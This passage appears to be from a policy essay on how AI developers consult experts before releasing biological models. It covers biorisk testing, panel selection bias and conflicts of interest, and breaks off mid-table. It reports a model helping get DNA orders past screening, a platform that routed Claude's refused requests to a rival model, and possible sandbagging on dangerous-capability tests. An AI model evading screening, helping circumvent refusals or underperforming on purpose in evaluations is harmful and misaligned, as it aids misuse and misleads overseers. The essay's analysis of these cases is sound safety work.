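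Experts who probe a model freely may still disagree about what they find. Anthropic reported that the biodefence experts who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached mixed conclusions. Some noticed that its answers showed more knowledge of certain aspects of weapons, but in a separate small experiment, even the best plan written with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail.

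In controlled trials, experts have the narrower job of grading participants' work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. The difference between the groups directly estimates uplift, at least for planning on paper, and depends less on whether the graders find AI frightening or exciting.

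Someone with a written plan for a weapon may still be unable to build it. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot study in a real laboratory, using basic and harmless procedures, and found no sign that access to Claude helped. With only eight participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. But all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Many specialists had argued that beginners would fail because they lacked laboratory skills that are hard to put into words. The pilot suggests that this obstacle may be smaller than the specialists thought, which Anthropic could not have learned by interviewing them.

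### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

By 2026, some outside testers were organisations with their own permanent sets of tests. xAI uses the evaluator LatchBio before and after it releases a model. OpenAI has repeatedly used SecureBio, which tests AI models for their potential to help with biological misuse. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timeline of the testing of OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

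The versions SecureBio tested shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One had all the safeguards planned for public release. Another lacked the biological classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, but the model could still refuse requests. A third, which OpenAI calls "railfree", had neither the classifiers nor the refusals.

SecureBio gave the model written tests and long tasks to carry out on its own, and its virologists also questioned the model by hand. Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for human experts. These scores leave out questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get. The model did slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on some tests and worse on others. On the tool-rebuilding test ReproBAIT, the railfree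 version scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, matching or beating the published results in some cases. SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct jump in biological ability.

The most important finding was that the first version of Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a SecureBio test of whether a model will help someone get dangerous orders past DNA suppliers' screening software. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, even with the classifiers switched off. Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and carried on helping, although the same methods might have worked for the dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported this in its preliminary findings, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

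Ordinary users would not have encountered the weakness because every version with full protection blocked all the requests. But SecureBio points out that people can sometimes trick classifiers and that a developer may switch them off for trusted users. A developer that gives scientists managed access may therefore depend heavily on the model's own refusals. A perfect score on the test that exposed a problem could also mean the developer has fixed little beyond that test. In its general rules, SecureBio tries to prevent this by keeping some tasks entirely private and giving companies only summary scores.

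The preliminary report was important because it came 18 days before the release. The final report came only four days before, which left very little time to retrain a model or to find another expert if the first result looked wrong.

SecureBio asks some companies to pay the costs of an assessment and accepts no money for other assessments. It says that payment never depends on the results, and it promises to disclose the funding, or lack of it, in every public report. This policy alone doesn't show whether OpenAI paid for the work on Astra. Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. For Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to get the model to perform at its best, and SecureBio kept control of the methods.

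A score on its own can mislead, so testers also have to judge what it means in practice. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree version of that model beat every earlier one on the DNA screening task and found an approach that fooled some systems. SecureBio added that a malicious person would find it inconvenient to carry out. This is an ordinary expert opinion, and a more worried specialist might have worded it differently.

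OpenAI also consulted individuals about Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science used the railfree version to look for sensitive, unpublished ideas about biological threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. This is a good reason, but as with ESM3, outsiders cannot check the experts' verdict.

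Hands-on testing also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews developers' reports on their models in detail, notes that OpenAI found more signs in Astra than in its predecessor that the model recognised when it was being tested. He worries that models may deliberately do worse in tests of dangerous abilities. There is no evidence that this happened in SecureBio's tests. If models start doing this often, testers will have to rely more on other evidence, including what happens after release.

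### The scientists in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence of that kind. It describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's Claude models for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved.

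| Research | What the scientists wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | A grant application | Blocked the application; Claude later helped edit related research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
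| How poxviruses disable immune defences | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Let it through |
| Animal venoms as a source of painkillers and other drugs | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones | Let most of it through |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Research help and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | Let most of it through |

Most published tests concern a different kind of user from the scientists in these cases. Anthropic's trials and OpenAI's exercise with the two pandemic experts dealt with people who lack specialist knowledge. These scientists already had training, and several had institutional backing. They wanted help with writing, analysis and planning, much as other scientists do. White's experiment with GPT-4, in which a trained chemist connected the model to professional sources, is closer to these cases than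 many later tests.

The scientists also used more than one model. The chikungunya application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developers built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. A pre-release test of Claude could show that it refuses, but not what a determined user would do next.

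Intent is even harder to test for, because the people who write a misuse test decide in advance which requests are dangerous. In the real cases, even Anthropic's investigators could not tell what the scientists were trying to do, because the research was dual-use. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that this uncertainty was one reason for withholding names. Even with the word "possible", the headline is much more definite than the evidence.

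Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The venom and toxin cases partly support this. Anthropic had designed its filters to stop beginners from making known weapons, and a filter strict enough to stop novel toxin research would also stop work on painkillers. But a scientific career is not enough to show that a user can be trusted, since everyone in these five cases had one. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to prefer controlling access over withholding them.

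These cases don't show that the earlier tests were aimed at the wrong people. Anthropic picked them as notable examples, and only from the activity it had detected. Beginners may have made cruder attempts that the filters stopped. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the bird flu case, it estimated that the weaker models had given only limited help, mainly with routine parts of the analysis and planning.

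The scientists in these cases were virologists and toxin researchers who wanted the best available model. Many of the experts a developer would naturally invite have the same skills and want the same thing, so they may find it hard to see work like their own as a threat.

### Benefits and scientific practice

In the exercises described so far, experts mostly looked for harm. OpenAI said that its account of GPT-4 concentrated on safety problems to encourage work on them, not because they necessarily outweighed the benefits. For the natural sciences, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking how a model changes the risks and where its mistakes could be dangerous. Neither question covers which research would go faster, so even a balanced panel that answered only these questions would tell the developer nothing about what would be lost by withholding the model.

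Some tests do measure one problem for scientists, the refusal of harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 144 harmless prompts, some of them close to risky subjects, that models should always answer. Another 149 prompts concern dual-use research, and SecureBio thinks models should answer them only for verified researchers. A model that refused everything would fail on all the harmless prompts, even though it would score perfectly on the dangerous ones.

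Developers also test benefits directly, but separately from dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the company worked with industry experts on tests of its life-science model in medicinal chemistry, laboratory procedures and other research tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers beneficial and dangerous abilities in separate sections. Industry experts are probably good judges of whether a model helps with drug discovery, but many of them will be potential customers. If they assess the benefits while biosecurity specialists assess the dangers, each group's bias affects a different part of the document, and neither group has to weigh the benefits against the dangers.

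A high score on such tests also does not mean that a model will help research. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner describes, tests this more directly. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have read the answers. It had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support the hypothesis being tested. If it did well, scientists might avoid some experiments that were going to fail, though 21 results are too few to draw broad conclusions about biology. The academics contributed facts that OpenAI could compare with the model's estimates, so whether they were enthusiasts mattered very little.

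Evidence of benefits may also appear too late for a consultation. On 24 November 2026, a week after Astra's release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins. Laboratory tests had found evidence that the designs bound to five targets. Outside experts consulted before the release could not have used these published results to weigh the ability as a benefit or a danger.

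Effects on scientific practice are the hardest to test for. A tester with a few days' access can't observe what happens to laboratories that fail the vetting, or to published results that depend on a model its developer later withdraws. The poxvirus case also raises a concern unrelated to weapons. If a scientist can produce a complete grant application in an hour, funding bodies may receive far more of them than their reviewers can read. Heather Frase, a specialist in operational testing who took part in the GPT-4 exercise, told Murgia that systems behave differently "once they're actually in use" and called for a public register of incidents. A register would help with problems that people recognise as incidents, but an overloaded grant panel probably wouldn't report itself. Before the release, a developer could have asked people who run funding programmes about this, and they could have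 answered without access to the model.

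## Selection bias: how panels come to over-represent enthusiasts

A panel can fill up with enthusiasts without anyone intending it. The developer draws up a list of possible experts, invites some of them, seats those who accept and reports the views of those still there at the end. Enthusiasts may be slightly more likely than their colleagues to get through each of these four stages, and the advantages multiply.

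### From the list to the final vote

The sampling frame is the list from which a developer draws its panel. Nobody keeps a register of everyone who knows about AI-designed proteins, so organisers tend to start with people they can easily find, such as customers, co-authors, conference speakers and users of an earlier model. The resulting list may leave out scientists who tried AI protein-design tools and gave them up.

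A consultation by Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, shows how a sampling frame can consist largely of users. When the US AI Safety Institute asked for comments on the safety of biological and chemical models, members of the network gathered views at two of its conferences and through a survey of its community. Their comment gave priority to safety checks on DNA synthesis, which would fall mainly on other people, and warned against "unduly burdensome barriers" to research. The advice may still be right, since a designed protein harms nobody until someone makes it. The network was also open about whom it had asked, but its comment cannot be taken as the opinion of biologists in general.

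Even a formal membership list can over-represent enthusiasts. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) ran 20 panels of English clinicians, who rated treatments for three conditions, including chronic back pain. They drew family doctors from a government database of 27,723, and mental health professionals from the lists of two specialist bodies, one of them an association of behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists. The mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than the family doctors did, on a nine-point scale. Their professional experience probably explains much of the difference, as the researchers suggest, but an association of people who practise a therapy is also likely to include few of its critics.

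Organisers then decide whom to invite, and they may choose people they know. In *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, a 1998 review of research on medical panels, Murphy, Black and colleagues warn that this will look biased. An invitation to "help scientists get the most from our model" will also attract different people from an invitation to help decide whether anyone should have the model.

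Enthusiasts probably become over-represented mainly when people decide whether to accept an invitation. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) points out that interest in a survey's topic can affect both whether people respond and what they answer. A protein designer who wants the model has a good reason to spend two days on a panel, especially if members get early access, while a virologist with no use for it would do the same work without that benefit. Some security specialists may refuse because they can't discuss what they know, or don't want their names attached to a product launch.

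Groups can differ a lot in how readily they accept invitations. In the mail-only part of Carpenter and colleagues' study, 16.8% of the invited mental health professionals took part, compared with 7.2% of the family doctors. For the panels that met in person, the organisers took the first 14 people to reply, reserving places for each profession on the mixed panels. This is a common-sense way to fill a panel, but it favours people keen enough, or with enough free time, to answer at once.

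Finally, some members drop out. Carpenter and colleagues lost fewer than one in ten between their two rounds, but consultations that last for weeks and cover several versions of a model take more effort. A sceptic who suspects the developer has already decided has little reason to stay. Even one absence can change a panel's average rating. The back-pain panel's fell because one generous rater was missing.

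Panel members can also attend but contribute little. Murphy and colleagues describe a study of six medical consensus conferences in which about a third of the members took part continuously, a third occasionally, and a third very little. Members with higher status and more relevant expertise took part more. If a panel on protein design includes one biosecurity specialist who hardly speaks, the published list of members will make the discussion look more balanced than it was.

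### How large the bias is

Let *p* be a person's chance of ending up on the panel. Let *y* be that person's answer, which is 1 for someone who favours open release and 0 for someone who doesn't. The organisers want the mean of *y* across the field. The panel gives them a weighted mean instead, in which each person counts in proportion to *p*. For a reasonably large panel, this is close to mean(*py*) / mean(*p*). Subtracting the mean of *y* gives:

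bias of the panel mean = Cov(*p*, *y*) / mean(*p*)

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), equals mean(*py*) − mean(*p*) × mean(*y*). It is positive when people who are more likely to join are also more likely to favour release. If joining and opinion are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero, no matter how few people accept.

Suppose a developer invites all 1,000 scientists in a field to join a panel. Of the 200 enthusiasts, 60% accept and 90% favour open release. Of the other 800, 20% accept and 40% favour it. The field therefore has 180 + 320 = 500 supporters of open release, or 50%. The panel has 120 enthusiasts, including 108 supporters, and 160 others, including 64 supporters, so 172 of its 280 members, or 61%, are supporters. The formula gives the same result: the covariance between acceptance and support is 0.172 − 0.28 × 0.50 = 0.032, and dividing it by the mean acceptance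 rate of 0.28 gives a bias of 0.114, or about 11 percentage points.

Inviting more people in the same way does not reduce this gap. *Unit non-response*, a chapter of an online textbook, states that non-response bias persists as a sample grows. A larger panel can even be more misleading. With 28 members, the usual margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so a careful reader would not rule out an even split. With 280 members, the margin shrinks to about six points, so the panel seems to show that most of the field favours release.

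The overall acceptance rate is a poor guide to the bias. In every row of this table, the field still splits evenly.

| Enthusiasts who accept | Others who accept | Overall acceptance | Support on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 28% | 61% |
| 90% | 30% | 42% | 61% |
| 90% | 25% | 38% | 64% |
| 60% | 40% | 44% | 54% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The panel with the lowest acceptance rate is the only accurate one, because enthusiasts and others in that panel accepted at the same rate. In the third row, the organisers worked hard to recruit more people but succeeded mainly with enthusiasts. The US National Academies warn that extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may similarly increase the bias of some survey estimates.

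Small advantages also compound over the four stages. If enthusiasts were one and a half times as likely as others to get through each stage, they would be about five times as likely to get through all four, and 68% of the panel would favour release. Worried experts can skew a panel in the same way. If the most eager fifth of the field were worried people, they might be three times as likely to join as the rest. With 10% of them and 60% of the rest favouring release, the field would again split evenly, but only 39% of the panel would favour it.

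### What medical panels show about users

Medical researchers have spent decades comparing doctors who perform a procedure with doctors who don't. RAND panels rate "indications" (descriptions of patients who might receive the procedure) from 1, extremely inappropriate, to 9, extremely appropriate. Their task resembles that of scientists who use a type of AI model and are asked when others should have it.

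Coulter and colleagues (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, compared two nine-member panels on spinal manipulation for low-back pain. One had only chiropractors, who perform the treatment, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. The chiropractors rated 1,570 indications twice each, according to RAND's *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (1992). Murphy and colleagues report that, of the indications on which each panel's members agreed, the chiropractors' panel judged 33% appropriate and the mixed panel 9%. Both panels still judged more indications inappropriate than appropriate.

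In a 1996 study, James Kahan and colleagues compared doctors who sat on the same panels. The panels covered six procedures and included doctors who performed the procedure, specialists who treated related diseases, and primary care doctors. The table shows the percentage of indications that each group rated appropriate, using figures from Murphy and colleagues' review.

| Procedure | Doctors who perform it | Related specialists | Primary care doctors |
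|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for a swollen abdominal artery | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries | 58% | 45% | 23% |
| Surgery to clear a neck artery | 34% | 16% | 14% |
| Cataract surgery | 53% | 54% | 40% |
| Heart bypass surgery | 47% | 39% | 31% |
| Angioplasty (opening a heart artery with a balloon) | 36% | 42% | 27% |

Doctors who performed a procedure rated it about one point higher on average than primary care doctors did. The primary care doctors also moved further towards the group's median between rounds, so some of their disagreement disappeared.

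Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, show how an average can hide this kind of division. They compared the three vascular surgeons on a nine-member panel on abdominal artery surgery with the other six doctors. Across 782 indications, the surgeons' ratings averaged 5.1 and the others' averaged 4.5. When the panel rated whether surgery was necessary, the gap grew to one point. Because all nine sat on the same panel, different evidence packs or chairs cannot explain the gap.

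Doctors on a panel may favour the treatments they perform, rather than treatment in general. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001) compared how a single panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rated two competing treatments. The surgeons rated bypass operations, which surgeons perform, 0.59 to 0.69 points higher than the cardiologists did. They rated angioplasty, which cardiologists perform, 0.64 to 1.22 points lower. If the surgeons had been keener on treatment in general, they would have rated both higher. The pattern isn't universal, though. In Kahan's study, the surgeons approved more uses of angioplasty than the cardiologists who performed it did.

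Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, collected 22 comparisons of members within panels and 30 between panels. They confirmed that doctors tend to favour procedures they perform. They also found that people who would have to meet a performance standard judged it more harshly than others did. This is perhaps the closest parallel to a panel on releasing scientific AI, where scientists judge restrictions that would apply to their own work. Apart from specialty, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that members' characteristics affected their judgments. Carpenter and colleagues likewise found only small effects of age and sex.

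None of these comparisons shows who was right. Murphy and colleagues suggest that specialists may know more about the evidence for their technique or less about the alternatives, and both could be true of protein designers.

The medical results also don't show how large the difference between users and non-users would be for AI. The Rosetta Commons survey doesn't show this either, because it asked only the network's own community. The difference could be smaller than in medicine, since scientists don't usually earn a fee each time they run a model. It could also be larger, because a surgeon who operates too often sees the patients who do badly, while a scientist who recommends release may never hear of any misuse. A developer could measure the difference by asking users and non-users in neighbouring fields the same question about release and reporting the two results separately.

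### Remedies and their costs

A developer can publish its sampling frame with little effort. Naming people could endanger some security specialists, so it can instead publish the rule for inclusion, such as everyone who has written a paper on protein design or DNA screening in the past five years, and the number of people the rule covers. Outsiders can then point out that the rule misses hospital doctors, or people whose work is secret. The developer has to publish early enough to respond, because publication alone doesn't correct the omission.

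In stratified random invitation, the organisers divide the sampling frame into groups and draw names by lot within each group. This stops them from choosing their friends, but it takes many invitations. Carpenter and colleagues invited 2,990 clinicians to fill 16 panels of about eleven people, or nearly 190 invitations per panel. A developer offering better pay and a more exciting subject would probably need fewer, but it might still have to tell dozens of people about an unreleased model. It could instead first ask people whether they would be willing to join a panel, and describe the model only to those who join. Drawing lots also brings in typical practitioners rather than leading ones, and it does not affect who accepts the invitation.

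Critics can nominate people the developer has never heard of. Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, advised the World Health Organization to ask as many relevant groups as practical for suitable candidates, though they found no research testing this. Campaign groups may nominate their firmest spokespeople, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that close-knit factions can move further apart in discussion. The developer could also choose mild critics to make the nominations. The developer would do better to add all the nominees to the sampling frame and then draw lots.

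Quotas reserve places for particular groups, and the medical evidence suggests that a release panel should define those groups by members' stakes and prior views. Balancing age and sex would probably do little about this bias, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons. In the example above, giving enthusiasts 20% of the places would bring the panel back to 50% support, but nobody knows the real share of enthusiasts in most fields. An equal split between enthusiasts and others, though it looks fair, would produce 65% support, which is further from the truth than the result with no quota. Candidates may also misstate their prior views to get a place, and people who have declared an opinion in advance may find it harder to change their minds.

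Payment can reduce selection bias by persuading people with no use for the model to join the panel. Early access appeals mainly to enthusiasts, so developers should pay members for their time and give access only where the work requires it. In the fourth row of the acceptance table, raising acceptance among non-enthusiasts from 20% to 40% cuts the bias from 11 points to 4. However, some government employees may not be allowed to accept payment, and being paid gives every member a financial tie to the developer.

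Records of refusals take little effort to keep, and a developer would learn as much about its own panel from few other remedies. The organisers can write down whom they invited, who refused and why, and how quickly the others accepted. They can also ask those who refuse whether, from what they know now, they would lean towards release. Murphy and colleagues found only one health study that compared doctors who declined to join a panel with those who agreed. In that study, willingness to join was unrelated to specialty, sex, years since qualification, country of graduation or higher degrees. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study did not compare the doctors' views on the subject.

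Reply times can also help reveal selection bias. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) uses them to estimate bias in a staff survey where satisfaction itself may affect who responds. If support for release falls steadily from the earliest replies to the latest, people who never replied may support it even less. A panel of a dozen can only hint at such a trend, but a survey of several hundred experts could reveal one.

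Reweighting counts the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. If enthusiasts are 43% of the panel but 20% of the field, the organisers reduce the combined weight of their answers to 20%. In the example, this gives exactly 50%. On small panels, the result can depend almost entirely on one or two people. With eight enthusiasts and two others, each of the others would have to count sixteen times as much as each enthusiast.

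Reweighting can also make the bias worse when people's opinions affect whether they join, as *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* warns. Suppose that 20% of the non-enthusiasts still accept overall, but the opponents of release among them are more eager to take part, so 24% of opponents accept and only 14% of supporters do. The unweighted panel now shows 55% support, because the two biases partly cancel. Reweighting by enthusiasm removes only one of them, so the estimate drops to 40%, further from the true figure, which is still 50%.

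Statisticians have methods for this harder problem. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses respondents' own ratings of an interview as a sign of how willing they were to take part. On one question in an American election survey, with an assumed non-response rate of 65%, the correction moved the answers only modestly towards "gotten worse". A developer could ask its panellists how much they had wanted to join, but a dozen answers would be too few for these methods.

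A developer with only a week should at least publish the list it chose experts from and keep the record of refusals. With more time, it can set quotas, choose experts at random within them and pay everyone the same rate. Reweighting the responses is mostly useful as a check. If plausible weights reverse the result, the developer should not announce that experts support its plan.

### When everyone in the field is a user

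Suppose only thirty laboratories in the world can properly judge a new model of viral genomes, and all of them want it. The developer invites all thirty, and all accept. By the formula, the bias is zero because the panel represents its field perfectly, even though every member is an enthusiast.

Most of the remedies are useless in this case. Drawing lots would only produce a smaller group of enthusiasts, and nobody would fill a quota for people without a stake. The developer has to widen the field instead, for example to virologists who use other methods, staff who screen DNA orders, and doctors who treat infections. This could help, since the approval rates of related specialists in Kahan's study mostly fell between those of the performers and the primary care doctors. However, these people know less about the model and will depend on its users to explain it.

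NICE, the English agency that writes medical guidelines, faced a similar problem. Fretheim and colleagues describe its rule that invited experts should "enter fully into any discussion" but not vote or help decide the final wording. Similarly, the thirty users could explain the model to a panel of neighbours, who would then make the recommendation. The users would still have a lot of influence because they would choose what to explain. Some might also refuse to serve without a vote.

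Coulter's chiropractors all performed spinal manipulation, yet they rejected more uses of it than they approved, perhaps because RAND asked them about specific patients rather than whether manipulation was good in general. A developer could likewise ask the thirty users about specific cases, stating who would get access, in what form and with which safeguards. It should then report the result as the view of thirty users, since "independent experts" would suggest a wider group.

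### When the experts chose their work because they were worried

People who think engineered pandemics are very unlikely rarely build careers on preventing them. A biosecurity panel may lean towards alarm even if the organisers choose experts at random and everyone accepts, because much of the selection happened when the members chose their careers.

In 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a workshop in Paris with about 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants strongly supported thresholds that would trigger agreed responses, and believed access controls were valuable. The summary does not describe how the organisers chose the participants. Including three sectors guards against a lean towards alarm only if some participants came to the subject for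 reasons other than worry. The workshop set out to find practical ways to manage risks, so inviting worried people made sense, but a developer that wanted to know how likely misuse was could not simply adopt its conclusions.

Adding enthusiasts until the panel's average looks moderate leaves out people in the middle. The developer would hear from two camps and might conclude that the whole field was bitterly divided. It would learn more from people who know the practical problems through jobs they took for other reasons, such as microbiologists who serve on laboratory safety committees or engineers who grow viruses for vaccines. They may know little about weapons, so they can't replace the biosecurity specialists, but they can say which steps are difficult in practice, and the specialists can reply.

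The record of refusals is especially useful for such a panel. If several virologists decline because they think the danger is too remote to be worth a day's work, their refusals are evidence about opinion in the field, which the developer would lose without a record.

Some of a panel's lean may also come from what its members learned about the threat, in which case a quota for unworried experts could replace informed members with less informed ones. Organisers can explore this by asking members what they believed before they entered the field and what changed their minds, though people's memories of their past opinions are not very reliable.

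### Whether a panel needs to be representative

Some would object that this treats a panel as an opinion poll. Whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus does not depend on how many scientists think so. One person who knows why a step fails is more useful than fifty who don't, so a developer might do better to look for the most knowledgeable people, or the widest range of arguments, without trying to match the balance of opinion in the field. The AlphaFold 2 experts who persuaded DeepMind to keep its low-confidence predictions were useful because they understood how biologists work, whether or not they were typical of the field.

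Reasonable evidence supports choosing a varied panel. Murphy and colleagues conclude that mixed groups, on balance, make better decisions than uniform ones, although conflict can cancel the advantage. They also cite a theoretical study by Robin Hogarth in which adding a member who disagreed with the others sometimes improved a group's accuracy more than adding a more accurate member. A member who makes the same mistakes as the others adds little. Hutchings and Raine likewise recommend drawing panels from several specialties because such panels can consider more opinions, not because they mirror the profession.

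Choosing experts for their knowledge is less reliable than it sounds. Fretheim and colleagues cite a comparison in which experts' published advice on treating heart attacks often conflicted with the combined results of clinical trials. They also cite a study in which authors with more expertise held stronger opinions before starting a review, spent less time on it and used less systematic methods.

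The objection is strongest when experts can demonstrate the answer to one another. In an experiment that Murphy and colleagues describe, groups with such a problem tended to adopt the correct answer whoever proposed it. On matters of judgment, groups whose members had similar status tended to follow the majority. In jury research, too, a view held by two-thirds of the members at the start usually becomes the verdict. Groups whose members all begin with similar views also tend to end up more extreme than groups with a dissenting minority. A single sceptic may therefore correct a factual error about a protein model, but probably can't stop a panel of enthusiasts from becoming more confident that the model's benefits justify the risk.

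How closely a panel needs to represent experts as a whole depends on what the developer asks and how it will use the answer. To find out whether a safeguard fails or a laboratory step works, the developer should choose people for what they know and publish their reasons instead of a vote. If it wants to say that most experts favour release, it has to show that the panel resembles the wider population of experts.

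## Conflicts of interest and the panel's independence

A panel that perfectly represents its field can still consist of people who stand to gain from a particular answer. The developer has to decide which interests disqualify someone and which it should only disclose. It also has to let the experts stay independent once they join.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest that could influence an expert's judgment, whether or not it does. A protein designer who owns shares in the developer has one, even if she would have given the same advice without them. The US National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003, replaced in 2021) took this view. It described conflict rules as "objective and prophylactic", meaning that they depend on a person's situation and involve no assessment of character.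 Organisers can therefore ask a scrupulous expert to step aside without accusing her of anything.

Bias is a leaning in someone's judgment, whatever its cause. The Academies treated a strong opinion as a possible source of bias, but not ordinarily as a conflict of interest. Someone who had testified in favour of open models could join a committee, preferably alongside people with other views. If she was also president of a society that campaigned for open models, she might have a conflict too. The Academies excluded people so committed to one view that they would not consider evidence against it.

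Expertise often comes with interests, but it is not itself a bias or a conflict. A leading protein designer will probably find her own papers among the panel's evidence, and the Academies accepted this. But they barred people from any committee whose central purpose was to evaluate their own work. Under that rule, a co-author of the Evo 2 paper could have given information to a panel on Evo 2's release but not joined it.

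The 2003 policy covered only current interests, so it would cover an application for a job at the developer but not the hope of applying next year. This is a large gap in a field where people move easily between universities and companies. POGO (2021), a US watchdog group, called the definition of a conflict in the Academies' replacement policy too narrow and warned of "potentially gaping loopholes".

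### The interests at stake

Different interests give experts reasons to prefer different answers, and some of those answers are surprising.

| Interest | Answer it may favour | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Whatever gets the expert invited back | Agree a fixed fee before the work starts |
| Shares in the developer | A release that earns money, which may mean managed access and not free weights | Take away the vote |
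| Research collaboration | A prompt release that brings credit to the joint work | Hear collaborators as witnesses |
| Early access | Continued access for the expert, and perhaps a delay for everyone else | Pay in money, and limit use of the model to the consultation |
| A competing product | Restrictions on the rival, or the publication of code worth copying | Withhold commercial details |
| Funding that depends on perceived danger | Restrictions, or at least more testing | Ask for the same disclosures as from industry |

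Most conflict-of-interest rules are based on sums of money. Boyd and Bero (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development: 4. Managing conflicts of interests*, report that two US research funders set the threshold for disclosure at $10,000 a year in income or 5% of a company's shares. A form built around such thresholds would miss much of what matters to scientists, such as six months' exclusive use of a model, which could make a young researcher's career but has no dollar value to declare.

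Ahmad and colleagues, who warned of "picking early winners", write that the problem needs addressing but do not propose a solution. Suppose a panellist with a start-up tries the protein model and learns that it designs good binders for her company's main drug target. She doesn't need to keep any of the designs, because knowing that the approach works is enough to begin planning laboratory work. If the panel then recommends a six-month delay, she can start that work while her competitors wait for the model. Early access can therefore bias a panellist towards delay as well as towards release.

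The Academies' 2003 policy offers a partial remedy. Committee members had a conflict of interest if they used confidential information from the committee for their own "direct and substantial economic benefit" or passed it on for someone else's benefit. A developer could write a similar rule into its contracts, ask panellists to list their current projects before they see the model, and restrict them to agreed tests, but panellists would still remember what worked.

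Funding that depends on there being a danger is easy to overlook, because disclosure forms usually cover ties to companies. A biosecurity group might depend on a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risks, and a firm that tests models might sell fewer tests if it kept finding nothing. One question would cover both these cases and the company founder's: "Would your income, or your group's funding, change if the panel concluded that the danger was small?" Little is known about how much such interests affect judgment. The New York Times (2014) observed that researchers had studied professional and ideological conflicts less than financial ones.

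### What drug committees show about financial ties

The most detailed evidence on experts' votes comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside scientists for advice on drugs. Members declare their financial interests to the FDA before each meeting, and an official reads out the relevant ones at the start. Because the FDA publishes transcripts, researchers can compare declared interests with votes.

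At a 2005 meeting on the safety of three painkillers, committee members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) suggests that such reversals are unusual. The researchers read the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting expert declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of attendances ended in a recusal. The researchers also examined one yes-or-no vote from each of 76 meetings about specific products. Leaving out unanimous votes, they compared how people with and without conflicts voted within the same meeting.

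| Declared tie | Meetings compared | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to voters without the tie | 95% confidence interval |
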